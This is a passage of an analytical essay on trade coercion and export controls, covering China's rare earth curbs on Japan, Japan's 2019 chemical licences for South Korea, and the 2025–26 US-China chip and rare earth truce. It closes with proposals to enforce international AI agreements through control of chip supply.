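In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could bring a Japanese military response. On 6 January 2026 China tightened controls on exports of dual-use goods to Japan. By July it had shipped no dysprosium or terbium to Japan that year, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. Both metals are used in magnets for electric car motors. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) found no major disruption to supplies of the more common light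 rare earths, which China's export controls do not cover.

Fifteen years of diversification had mostly covered those light metals. Lynas first produced separated dysprosium only in 2025. Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium from all countries in the first half of 2026, down 82% on a year earlier, according to *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Vekasi had warned that Japanese trade data did not separate the scarce heavy metals from the rest. A fall in Japan's average dependence on China could therefore hide a dependence on Chinese heavy metals that had barely changed.

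Yttrium, which manufacturers of chip-making equipment need, is the clearest example. China sold Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 887 tonnes a year earlier. Its total exports fell by only 26%, to 934 tonnes, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report on yttrium exports (2026). Sales to other countries must therefore have more than doubled, though the trade conflict with Washington had depressed the earlier figure. In October, Naumova (2026) relayed in the Russian newspaper Kommersant a *Financial Times* report that Japan's stocks would last only a few months and that yttrium cost $9 a kilogram inside China and at least $1,150 outside. Japan's government denied that stocks were about to run out.

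None of this had changed Japan's policy by late 2026. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Takaichi said Japan's position on Taiwan remained the same, and she held no talks with President Xi Jinping, according to The Korea Times' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026). In 2010 China had wanted Japan to release one man, which caused Japan some embarrassment, but a retraction over Taiwan would have affected Japan's security and its alliance with the United States.

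### Japan's licences for South Korea

In 2019 Japan was the supplier. In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans it had used as forced labour during the Second World War. Japan maintained that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. On 4 July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for every shipment of three chemicals to South Korea, and each licence could take up to 90 days. In August it decided to remove South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners.

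The Japanese government cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls and denied that it was retaliating. But when it announced the measure, it also complained that South Korea had offered no satisfactory solution to the forced labour dispute, so few South Koreans believed the denial.

Japan dominated the world supply of all three chemicals, yet no major South Korean chip plant is known to have stopped for lack of them. The memory chip market was in a slump, and manufacturers had stocks. Japan approved its first shipments in August and eased the rule for photoresists that December. The threat alone prompted a search for other suppliers, which went differently for each chemical.

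Hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers, was the easiest to replace. The South Korean company Soulbrain expanded production of the liquid form, and SK Materials began mass-producing the gas in 2020. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020. Operating profit at the Japanese producer Stella Chemifa fell by about a third in the year to March 2020.

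Photoresists are light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits, and Japan restricted those for the most advanced printing machines. Manufacturers take a long time to approve a new photoresist because a small flaw can ruin a batch of chips. Samsung apparently turned to a Belgian plant part-owned by the Japanese company JSR. It was still buying from a Japanese company, but licensing officials in Tokyo could not stop the shipments. The American company DuPont also agreed to make photoresists in South Korea.

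The third chemical, fluorinated polyimide, goes into flexible screens. South Korean companies such as Kolon already made similar films, and Samsung began using very thin glass in some folding phones.

In March 2023, South Korea's new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, announced that a Korean foundation would pay the forced labour victims, without requiring money from the Japanese companies. Later that month, Japan lifted the restrictions on the three chemicals and South Korea withdrew its WTO complaint. Japan got much of what it wanted, but only after nearly four years, when it had lost most of its leverage over hydrogen fluoride. Yoon also wanted closer ties with Japan because of North Korea, which probably explains the settlement better than the export restrictions do.

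The table compares the speed of substitution. The South Korean figures are import shares from the country's trade data, in which the polyimide category is broader than the restricted product. The last column applies the first section's formula for the size of a loss to each input separately, and assumes that switching between suppliers became neither easier nor harder.

| Input | Supplier's share before | Supplier's share after | Fall in the loss from a cut-off |
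|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths, China to Japan | 82% (2010) | 49% (early 2012) | 61% |
| Hydrogen fluoride, Japan to South Korea | 42% (2018) | 8% (2022) | 85% |
| Photoresists, Japan to South Korea | 93% (2018) | 77% (2022) | 45% |
| Fluorinated polyimide, Japan to South Korea | 45% (2018) | 33% (2022) | 33% |

The first figure would be 40% if rerouted metal were counted as Chinese. The hydrogen fluoride figure probably understates the change, since import shares leave out what South Korea now makes itself.

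### Why countries leave early, and why restraint can pay

Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell by only 16 percentage points, but the estimated loss from a cut-off fell by almost half. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, explain that a supplier's power grows disproportionately as it approaches complete control, so a customer gains most from its first alternative. In the formula, cutting a supplier's share from 95% to 85% reduces the loss about five times as much as cutting it from 60% to 50%. A country that fears pressure can therefore protect itself considerably with one small alternative supplier, and it does best to start developing one before anyone threatens it.

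The three economists worry about what happens when many countries do this. Because a payment system's value comes from its size, each country that leaves gives the others another reason to leave. Each decision can make sense for the country making it, but together they make everyone poorer, including the dominant power. The argument is convincing for payments but weaker for metals. When Japan buys from Lynas, Chinese dysprosium is no less useful to a German magnet maker, who may even gain from having a second supplier.

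Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant country can gain by limiting its own threats. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a customer can build its own supply at an extra cost of 2 a year, while giving in to a threat would cost it 10. It will build if it thinks the chance of a threat in any year is above 0.2. The supplier earns 3 a year from the trade and can extract another 4 each time it makes a threat. If the customer expects a threat every second year, it builds, and the supplier loses both the trade and the leverage. If the supplier can bind itself to one threat in ten years, the customer keeps buying and the supplier earns an average of 3.4 a year.

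That limit is hard to make believable, because once the customer has decided to stay, every extra threat would bring in another 4. Clayton and colleagues propose the same solution Frieden saw in the postwar order, in which the dominant power submits to the rules of bodies such as the WTO.

Japan's record suggests that fear of a cut-off alone changes companies' behavior less than this theory implies. China had been tightening its quotas for five years before 2010, yet Japan still bought over 90% of its rare earths there, by Vekasi's count. Companies bought the cheapest metal until shipments stopped, and by 2026 they were short of heavy rare earths despite the warning of 2010. A supplier that keeps its prices low and rarely makes threats may keep its leverage for a long time.

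China may be attempting something like this while it punishes Japan. It still grants licences to some Japanese companies, partly so that they do not leave Chinese supply chains altogether, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report on rare earth exports (2026). But China grants these licences case by case, so they do not commit it to granting more. Japan and the other members of the Group of Seven rich democracies have pledged to cut their reliance on any one country for rare earths to at most 60% by 2030. Japan had already roughly reached that level by weight in 2018, so the pledge will help it only if the limit applies separately to each of dysprosium, terbium and yttrium.

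## The United States–China truce over chips and rare earths

The United States depends on the same Chinese metals as Japan, but it can withhold technology that China badly needs for making advanced chips. Each government restricted these exports to the other in 2025, and at the end of October they agreed to suspend their newest controls for a year. They later extended the truce to January 2027. Neither trusts the other and no inspectors are involved, so the truce relies more heavily on mutual economic cost than any of the earlier cases.

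### What each side can withhold

Chipmaking has split into stages, most of them controlled by very few firms (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026). Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, sell nearly all the software for designing modern chips, and American firms such as Nvidia dominate design itself. ASML has a near-monopoly on extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the smallest circuits, and TSMC leads in making the most advanced processors. Natalucci and Rebucci's *Chips & tokens at the fault lines* cites estimates that China is probably still 5–10 years from making design software or printing machines good enough to free it from American technology.

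The United States controls the foreign stages of chip production through its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which gives it authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. A TSMC plant in Taiwan uses American tools, so selling a chip to a Chinese customer can require an American licence even if the chip never enters the United States. Washington claimed similar authority during the Siberian pipeline dispute, but European companies then had other sources for much of what they needed. Every modern chip now depends at some stage on American software or tools. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, expanded the rule again with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

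China mines more than 60% of the world's rare earths and does 90% of the processing. Because ore from other countries mostly goes to China for refining, Beijing can restrict world supply at its own border. Natalucci and Rebucci estimate that meaningful independence from Chinese processing is at least five years away, even if investment goes well. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) also puts China's share of primary gallium, which is used in radio and power chips, at 99%, and its share of natural graphite at about 80%. When the United States tightened its chip controls in December 2024, China responded by banning sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers.

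The potential losses far exceed the value of the metals. The International Energy Agency estimated that a Chinese block on rare earth magnets could cost the American and European economies about $1.5 trillion a year, according to *The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026), a Guardian column republished by ChinaTechNews. American fighter jets, submarines and missiles also need these magnets.

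Each country's export controls also hurt its own companies. China buys between a third and a half of the world's semiconductors, depending on the measure and the year, and American chip designers use the revenue from their sales there to pay for research. When Chinese companies can't ship rare earths, they lose foreign customers, who start paying for mines and refineries elsewhere.

### The escalation of 2025

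President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points soon after taking office and by another 10 on 4 March. Further increases in April brought the new tariffs to 145%, and China responded by raising its own to 125%. On 4 April China also began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths and for magnets containing them.

The licences hurt some manufacturers more than the tariffs did. Chinese customs figures show that magnet exports fell to about 1,240 tonnes in May, roughly a quarter of the level a year earlier, and that only 46 tonnes went to the United States. Ford shut its Chicago plant for a week that month because it had run short of magnets.

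In mid-May the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut most of the new tariffs for 90 days. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. American officials thought this covered the licence requirement for rare earths, but that requirement formally applied to exports to every country, and China kept it. The Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world might break American export rules, and Beijing complained that this undermined the deal. On 30 May Trump said China had "totally violated" the agreement. By then Washington had told the design software companies to stop selling to China.

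Each side had now cut off something the other could not replace. They began trading concessions at talks in London in June. The United States eased its restrictions on chip software, and China approved more magnet shipments. China's magnet exports to the United States rose to 353 tonnes that month, more than seven times the May figure. In August the United States also approved some Nvidia and AMD chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. Natalucci and Rebucci note that China kept its April licensing system throughout, and that American manufacturers still had supply problems.

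The truce nearly collapsed that autumn. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Listed companies could often avoid the restrictions by buying through unlisted subsidiaries. On 29 September, BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed ones.

China responded on 9 October with six announcements, its broadest export controls to date. One, based on the same logic as the Foreign Direct Product Rule, would have required a Chinese licence for certain goods made and sold outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November.

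Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and both backed down. China suspended its October controls until November 2026, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period, and the two countries extended their tariff truce by a year. China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

Both governments kept the legal power to resume their controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026 "absent a future extension", and the law firm Paul Weiss explained that the licence requirements would then automatically take effect again. Restoring the UN sanctions on Iran took a complaint and a vote, but these controls return if a government does nothing, so a government that wants to preserve the truce has to act. This makes the penalty more believable, since an official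 who lets a deadline pass has much less to defend than one who announces a new embargo.

### Nexperia and the stopped car plants

While the United States and China were still escalating, the Dutch government set off a separate crisis. Nexperia, based in the Netherlands, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, many of which cost a few cents. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia.

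On 30 September 2025, one day after that rule took effect, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions. An Amsterdam court soon suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. The government said he was mismanaging the company and might move its technology and production out of Europe. It denied acting under American pressure, although court papers showed that American officials had told the government in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace him to gain an exemption from the rule.

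China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory on 4 October. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of the output to China, where workers cut the wafers into chips and packaged them. Carmakers use hundreds of these chips in each vehicle. Other companies make similar chips, but a carmaker has to test and approve a replacement, which can take months. On 28 October Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and European manufacturers warned that they might have to stop production too.

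After Busan, China began allowing exports for civilian use. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The dispute inside the company continued into 2026 because the Dutch headquarters and the Chinese factory no longer accepted each other's authority and the headquarters had stopped supplying wafers.

Natalucci and Rebucci count packaging and older types of chip among China's strengths, and the Nexperia dispute shows how much disruption these can cause. It also shows a weakness in using mutual economic cost to keep order. Honda had no say in the dispute, and the Dutch government was not a party to the talks between Washington and Beijing, yet its decision nearly added a European car crisis to them. The threat of economic harm deters a government only if it expects that harm, and the Dutch government appears to have underestimated how quickly China would stop the exports and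 how soon carmakers would run out of parts.

### The truce in 2026

At first the truce restrained the United States on matters outside its terms. Natalucci and Rebucci report that Washington dropped planned sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking of American telephone companies. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption against licensing certain chips for China with case-by-case review. The rule capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

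Trump and Xi reaffirmed the truce in Beijing on 14–15 May, but it was under strain again within weeks. The Pentagon labelled leading Chinese technology companies as linked to the Chinese military, and on 22 June China barred exporters from supplying dual-use goods to ten American companies (Seth 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*). Two of the ten, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are central to American plans to replace Chinese supply. China also excluded 46 American firms from government contracts.

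The leaders met for a third time in Washington in September. According to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026), they cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and extended the truce, due to expire on 10 November, by only two months. Rao (2026) observed in *Washington and Beijing extend trade truce despite simmering tensions* that expectations for the meeting had been low.

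Then, on 16 November, Washington issued new chip controls. They were mainly about remote access. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips can still rent them in, say, a Malaysian data centre and send its work there over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how the rule tries to stop this:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent.
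- The threshold is 12 million units of what the rule calls total processing performance. One Nvidia H200 counts for about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of these chips. Data centres that work as a linked group count as one.
- Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt.
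- Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule kept the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced computing. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. They reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

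Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry complained that the restrictions departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. The ministry could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony end as scheduled on 27 November, but on 24 November it extended the suspension. The same day, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

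The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026. The dates come from BIS, Xinhua and The Straits Times.

| Measure | Status | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| Tariff relief on both sides | in force | 10 January 2027 |
| China's rare earth controls of October 2025 | suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for American buyers | suspended | 27 January 2027 |
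| China's ban on dual-use goods for American military users | in force | none |
| American rule on remote access to chips | in force | 17 February 2027, when the 90 days end |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) contains the American extension. Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) covers the Chinese one. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) gives the later date for gallium and the other two metals, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that the military ban remains.

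### Economic mutually assured destruction

Natalucci and Rebucci think that mutual vulnerability now prevents either country from cutting its ties with the other. They call this economic mutually assured destruction, or EMAD, after the nuclear doctrine, though by destruction they mean severe disruption. The weaker side only has to make an attack too expensive, even if it cannot match the stronger side. They expect several years of "unstable stability", in which crises break out and end with both sides backing down.

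They compare this with the older view that only the United States can coerce, the kind of one-sided dependence Hirschman described. On that view Washington would escalate and Beijing would give way, Chinese retaliation would be mostly symbolic, and companies would worry only about American policy. EMAD makes three different predictions:

1. Both governments escalate, and both show that they can do comparable damage.
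2. Both then stand down, but neither dismantles its controls.
3. Companies start to talk about Chinese export restrictions as well as American ones, especially in semiconductors and critical minerals.

The economists rely on the events of 2025 for the first two. China matched the American tariffs and answered the Affiliates Rule within ten days, and at Busan both governments suspended their measures without repealing them. For the third, the economists counted how often companies around the world mentioned each country's restrictions when presenting their earnings. American restrictions dominated from 2019 to late 2024. Mentions of Chinese restrictions then rose quickly, and by the end of 2025 the gap was under ten percentage points.

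The evidence for the first prediction is convincing, because a country with only symbolic weapons could not have made Ford stop a production line. The second prediction is less useful as a test, because a government that only wanted time to rearm would also suspend its controls and keep the law behind them. Companies would also mention Chinese controls as soon as shipments stopped, whether or not the controls had changed anyone's policy. The paper appeared in August 2026, when the events it explains were already known.

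The November 2026 chip rule is a fairer test, and the result is mixed. The United States escalated and China protested but did not retaliate, which seems to fit the older view. But China had retaliated in June over the Pentagon's list, and the United States did not revive the Affiliates Rule or raise its tariffs. If heavy losses for both countries discourage large breaches and also the punishment of small ones, that would explain why the United States tightened its controls without abandoning the truce, and why China did not retaliate.

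Beijing may have held back for other reasons. The Straits Times points out that Xi wants calm relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and that he may prefer to settle disputes directly with Trump, whom he was due to meet again in Florida in December. Trump had also just lobbied successfully for Jensen Huang, a strong supporter of chip sales to China, to return as head of Nvidia. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thinks Beijing is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and retains a "re-escalation switch". If he is right, the threat of retaliation remains, but it applies more to the next American restriction than to this one.

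*Managing Sino-American interdependence* (Xu, 2026) offers a Chinese version of the same thesis, writing of "mutually assured economic pain." It argues that trade between Europe and Russia failed to prevent war because it was lopsided and concentrated in one sector, whereas American and Chinese companies are embedded in the same production networks. That is true of the relationship as a whole, but the threats that produced the truce concern a handful of chip technologies and metals, which are about as concentrated as Russian gas was.

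Natalucci and Rebucci draw a parallel with the Strait of Hormuz, where a much weaker Iran could hurt the United States enough to give both countries a reason to negotiate. They reached an agreement, but it broke down after three weeks. The comparison supports the claim that mutual losses lead governments to negotiate, but it gives less reason to expect a lasting deal.

### Buying time to rearm

The Guardian column is more pessimistic, arguing that neither government has used the truce to build assurances against a new conflict and that both are preparing for one. During the Covid pandemic, Xi called for foreign production chains to become more dependent on China so that China could deter others from cutting off its supplies. American policy has meanwhile spread well beyond the "small yard" of sensitive technologies that the Biden administration said it would fence off.

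In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare earth mine. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium-praseodymium for ten years, far above the market price at the time. This protects the mine from the low prices that bankrupted Molycorp, so China can no longer ruin it by cutting prices. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026) lists other projects in Canada, Australia, Norway and Japan that could significantly weaken China's position by the early 2030s if they reach their planned capacity.

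China's decision to put MP Materials on its control list makes sense, because the company would one day deprive Beijing of its leverage, and restricting the company's access to Chinese goods may delay that. According to the Guardian column, China has also threatened to punish countries that try to reduce their dependence on its minerals. Both moves suggest that Beijing does not think its position is secure.

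China is trying to escape its own dependence too. In RUSI's *Limits of Economic Deterrence in the US-China Tech Competition* (2025), Creemers and Hurel argued that American controls led Chinese companies to support their government's plans for home-grown technology. Huawei kept improving its phone chips without access to the best factories and equipment, though more slowly and at greater cost. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. It had not yet made working chips, but people close to the project thought it realistically could by 2030. That is near the early end of the 5–10 years that Natalucci and Rebucci cite, though a prototype is still far from mass production.

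Even small alternative suppliers would considerably weaken China's threats. By Clayton and colleagues' formula, the loss from a cut-off would halve if China's share of gallium fell from 99% to 90%, and would roughly halve if its share of rare earth processing fell from 90% to 70%.

Natalucci and Rebucci accept that the balance lasts only while each country keeps its leverage, so their disagreement with the column is mostly about time. They think several years of mutual vulnerability are enough for companies to plan around. For a government, the end of that period matters more. If Beijing expects the United States to have its own magnets by the early 2030s, it has a reason to use its rare earth controls before then, while they still work. Washington has the same reason to use its chip controls early if it expects China to develop substitutes. The truce may therefore become less stable as either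 country gets closer to replacing the other's supplies.

Renewing the truce for two months at a time probably weakens it further. Frequent deadlines keep both sides aware of the penalty for breaking it, but they also give a carmaker that could lose its magnets in January good reason to pay for another supplier. Each company that does so slightly reduces the potential loss that keeps the truce in place.

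### Which threat would last longer

Camba asks what would happen if both governments used their controls to the full, and concludes that the American ones would last longer. He compares them on five points:

- **Durability.** High prices after a rare earth cut-off attract new mines and refineries, whereas chip controls keep China from learning how to make the best products.
- **Replaceability.** Western countries have rare earth deposits and invented much of the refining technology. American and allied companies supply about 90% of the world's chip-making equipment.
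- **Precision.** American rules can single out chips above a given performance. A rare earth ban also hits Chinese manufacturers.
- **Feedback.** Each use of the rare earth weapon prompts more investment elsewhere, while chip sales pay for the next American generation.
- **Sustainability.** Pollution and rising costs burden Chinese refining, but the American chip industry has deep financial backing.

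Camba's point about durability fits Europe's rapid replacement of Russian gas better than it fits Japan. He cites Japan's response to the 2010 stoppage as a success, but in 2026 Japanese companies were again short of dysprosium and yttrium. He acknowledges that heavy rare earths are much harder to replace than light ones. Stockpiles help only for a while. Hyundai and Kia held about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets, and the American defence stockpile could sustain some production for several months.

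The claim about precision is doubtful. Camba argues that export controls raise prices inside China because traders hoard metal. But an export ban should normally leave more metal in China, and yttrium was far cheaper there than abroad in October 2026. China has also shown that it can aim its controls at a single country or at ten named companies.

Feedback can also work against the United States. If Washington forbids sales of the best American chips to China, chipmakers cannot use revenue from those sales to fund the next generation. Beijing has signalled that it wants to limit purchases even of the H200, which Washington allows.

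Even if Camba is right about which controls would last longer, the threat that would do harm sooner may deter more. Suppose a rare earth cut-off would cost the United States 4 units a year for five years, starting next year. A chip cut-off would cost China the same amount each year for ten years, but only from the third year on, because the chips it already has would keep working. At a discount factor of 0.9, the present value of the loss is 14.7 units from the rare earth cut-off and 19 from the chip cut-off. For a government that cares much less about the future, with a discount factor of 0.7, the rare earth cut-off is the larger threat, with a loss of 7.8 units compared with 4.4 from the chip cut-off.

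The US government showed little tolerance for economic losses in 2025. In April it paused most of its new tariffs on every country except China after American shares, bonds and the dollar all fell. Car plants were short of magnets within two months of China's licensing rule. Camba himself says the rare earth threat secured the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. His argument is stronger as a forecast for the 2030s than as an account of which country could force the other to back down in 2025.

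### Noticing a breach and agreeing that it is one

Much of the truce is easy to monitor because the United States publishes its export rules and China announces its suspensions. Neither government could secretly revive its autumn 2025 measures and still expect companies to obey them.

Licensing is harder to check because a three-month wait for a licence may be due to a shortage of officials or an instruction from above, and the ministry need not explain which. In November 2026 China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, but Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) adds that exporters must still apply for permission to supply them. Beijing can therefore formally honour the suspension while delaying shipments.

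Customs figures provide only a partial check on whether China is keeping to the truce. They showed the collapse in magnet exports in the spring of 2025 and the recovery in June, each with a delay of a few weeks, but they do not show which export license applications China refused. Total exports could return to normal while an American missile maker received nothing. That would not break the truce, because the ban on military users remains in force.

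The United States has a similar problem with chips. Smugglers buy them through shell companies in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia and send them on with false papers. Camba cites a working paper from the Center for a New American Security which estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was about 140,000, or 6–10% of China's AI computing power. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, so officials can hardly tell whether enforcement is improving.

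Renting computing power overseas undermines the controls more than smuggling does. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling only 7%. Companies did much of this renting openly, believing it was legal. BIS now disputes that some past arrangements were legal, though the law firm Morrison Foerster calls its legal claims "contestable". Washington's main difficulty was therefore a gap in its own rules, which better detection could not have closed.

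The smuggling does not necessarily break any promise by the Chinese government, which never accepted the American chip controls and regards them as illegitimate. CoCom's members agreed that the Soviet Union should not have the propeller machines, and Japan eventually policed its own companies. China would be happy to see the chip controls fail, so the United States can't expect it to do the same.

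The two governments disagree about what they promised in the Busan deal, and they published separate accounts of it. According to the National Law Review, China was to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which would in effect remove some controls dating from 2023. China's own announcements suspended particular measures for fixed periods and left the licensing system in place. An American official could see the June restrictions on MP Materials as a clear breach, while Beijing saw them as a response to the Pentagon's list, which it considered a hostile act during a truce.

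The two sides have the same argument over the November rule, with their roles reversed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. If so, the United States added nothing that the truce ruled out. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to the "common understandings" between the two sides. The ministry did not identify a clause, and the published Busan terms do not seem to contain one that covers renting computing power.

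Vague promises weaken deterrence. Beijing was certain to notice a published rule, but if Washington thought the promise was unclear enough that China would retaliate only one time in three, then p, the chance of detection and punishment, would be 0.33. That is too low to deter a breach even with the permanent losses in the first worked example. Vagueness also makes retaliation more dangerous, because a government that believes it kept its promise will treat the punishment as a new attack and retaliate in turn. This happened between the two governments after Geneva and again in the autumn of 2025.

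Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, explained the rule charitably to The Straits Times, saying that different American agencies have "different practices". That explanation lets Beijing overlook the rule without appearing weak, but it is hard to reconcile with the American press release, which credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had led the American side in Geneva.

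Zhou added that China's response would depend on how much the restrictions hurt Chinese companies, which depends on how strictly Washington enforces them. Existing data centres have until 17 February to obtain licences, but the minerals pause expires on 27 January and the rest of the truce on 10 January. Beijing will therefore have to decide whether to renew them before it knows how strictly Washington will enforce the restrictions.

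## Proposals to enforce AI agreements through chips and trade

Most proposals for AI agreements would withhold the chips at the centre of the truce from any country that stays out of the agreement or violates it. Under these proposals, governments would limit how powerful AI systems become, which neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to do.

### Why the proposals start with chips

Companies train an AI model by running thousands of AI chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. Engineers know the methods and anyone can copy software, but the chips are physical, expensive and very hard to make. A government that controls the chip supply can estimate how much computing power a country has and stop it from getting more. In the compliance condition, being able to make that estimate raises p, and being able to cut off supply raises L.

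The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, describes the supply chain as extremely narrow. The table adds packaging to the stages MIRI lists.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | mostly Nvidia | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
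| Advanced packaging | mostly TSMC | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands |

Advanced packaging connects the processor to its memory with very fine wiring, which is much harder than the packaging done at Nexperia's Chinese factory. No country has every stage of production within its borders, although the Foreign Direct Product Rule gives the US government some control over most of them.

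In November 2026 Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, and that they were probably many years behind. He was defending American policy, but his estimate is close to the 5–10 years that Natalucci and Rebucci cite.

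The countries that hold the chokepoints are organising against China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the United States and eight partners had agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to China-related risks. An agreement with China as a founding member would have to use the same controls for a different purpose.

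### Certified countries and "Chips for Peace"

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries, rather than companies or individual AI systems. To be certified, a government would have to apply agreed safety standards to civilian AI on its territory. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could also withhold chips from that country. The body would judge who had met the standards, and national governments would apply the penalties. Civil aviation already works somewhat like this, since the United States can restrict airlines from countries whose safety oversight falls below international standards.

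The import ban would be hard to apply because AI leaves no trace in most goods. A customs officer can't tell whether a car's designers used an uncertified model, just as nobody could tell whether a circuit board had been cleaned with CFCs. Members could ban all imports from an uncertified country, but if that country were China, the ban would hurt their own economies so badly that few would believe the threat.

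Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. It proposes that the United States and its allies make three commitments: to regulate their own most advanced AI, to share its benefits with other countries, and to keep outsiders from undermining the first two. Their control over chips and chip-making equipment would help them keep the third.

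India's 1974 nuclear test shows the risk in sharing such technology. A club could reduce this risk by lending computing power over the internet instead of shipping chips, because the club could then cut off a borrower at any time. O'Keefe's proposal is an outline, and it leaves open much about who would rule on a breach. The club would start with the United States and its allies, so it resembles CoCom more than an agreement between rivals.

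### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They think nobody knows how to make such a system safe and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, so they want a halt that could last for decades. A government that puts the risk much lower would find the sacrifices involved absurd.

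The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover training runs of a size that companies had already completed by 2025. People could keep using existing models.

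Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 in steady use performs very roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about four years to reach the banned level.

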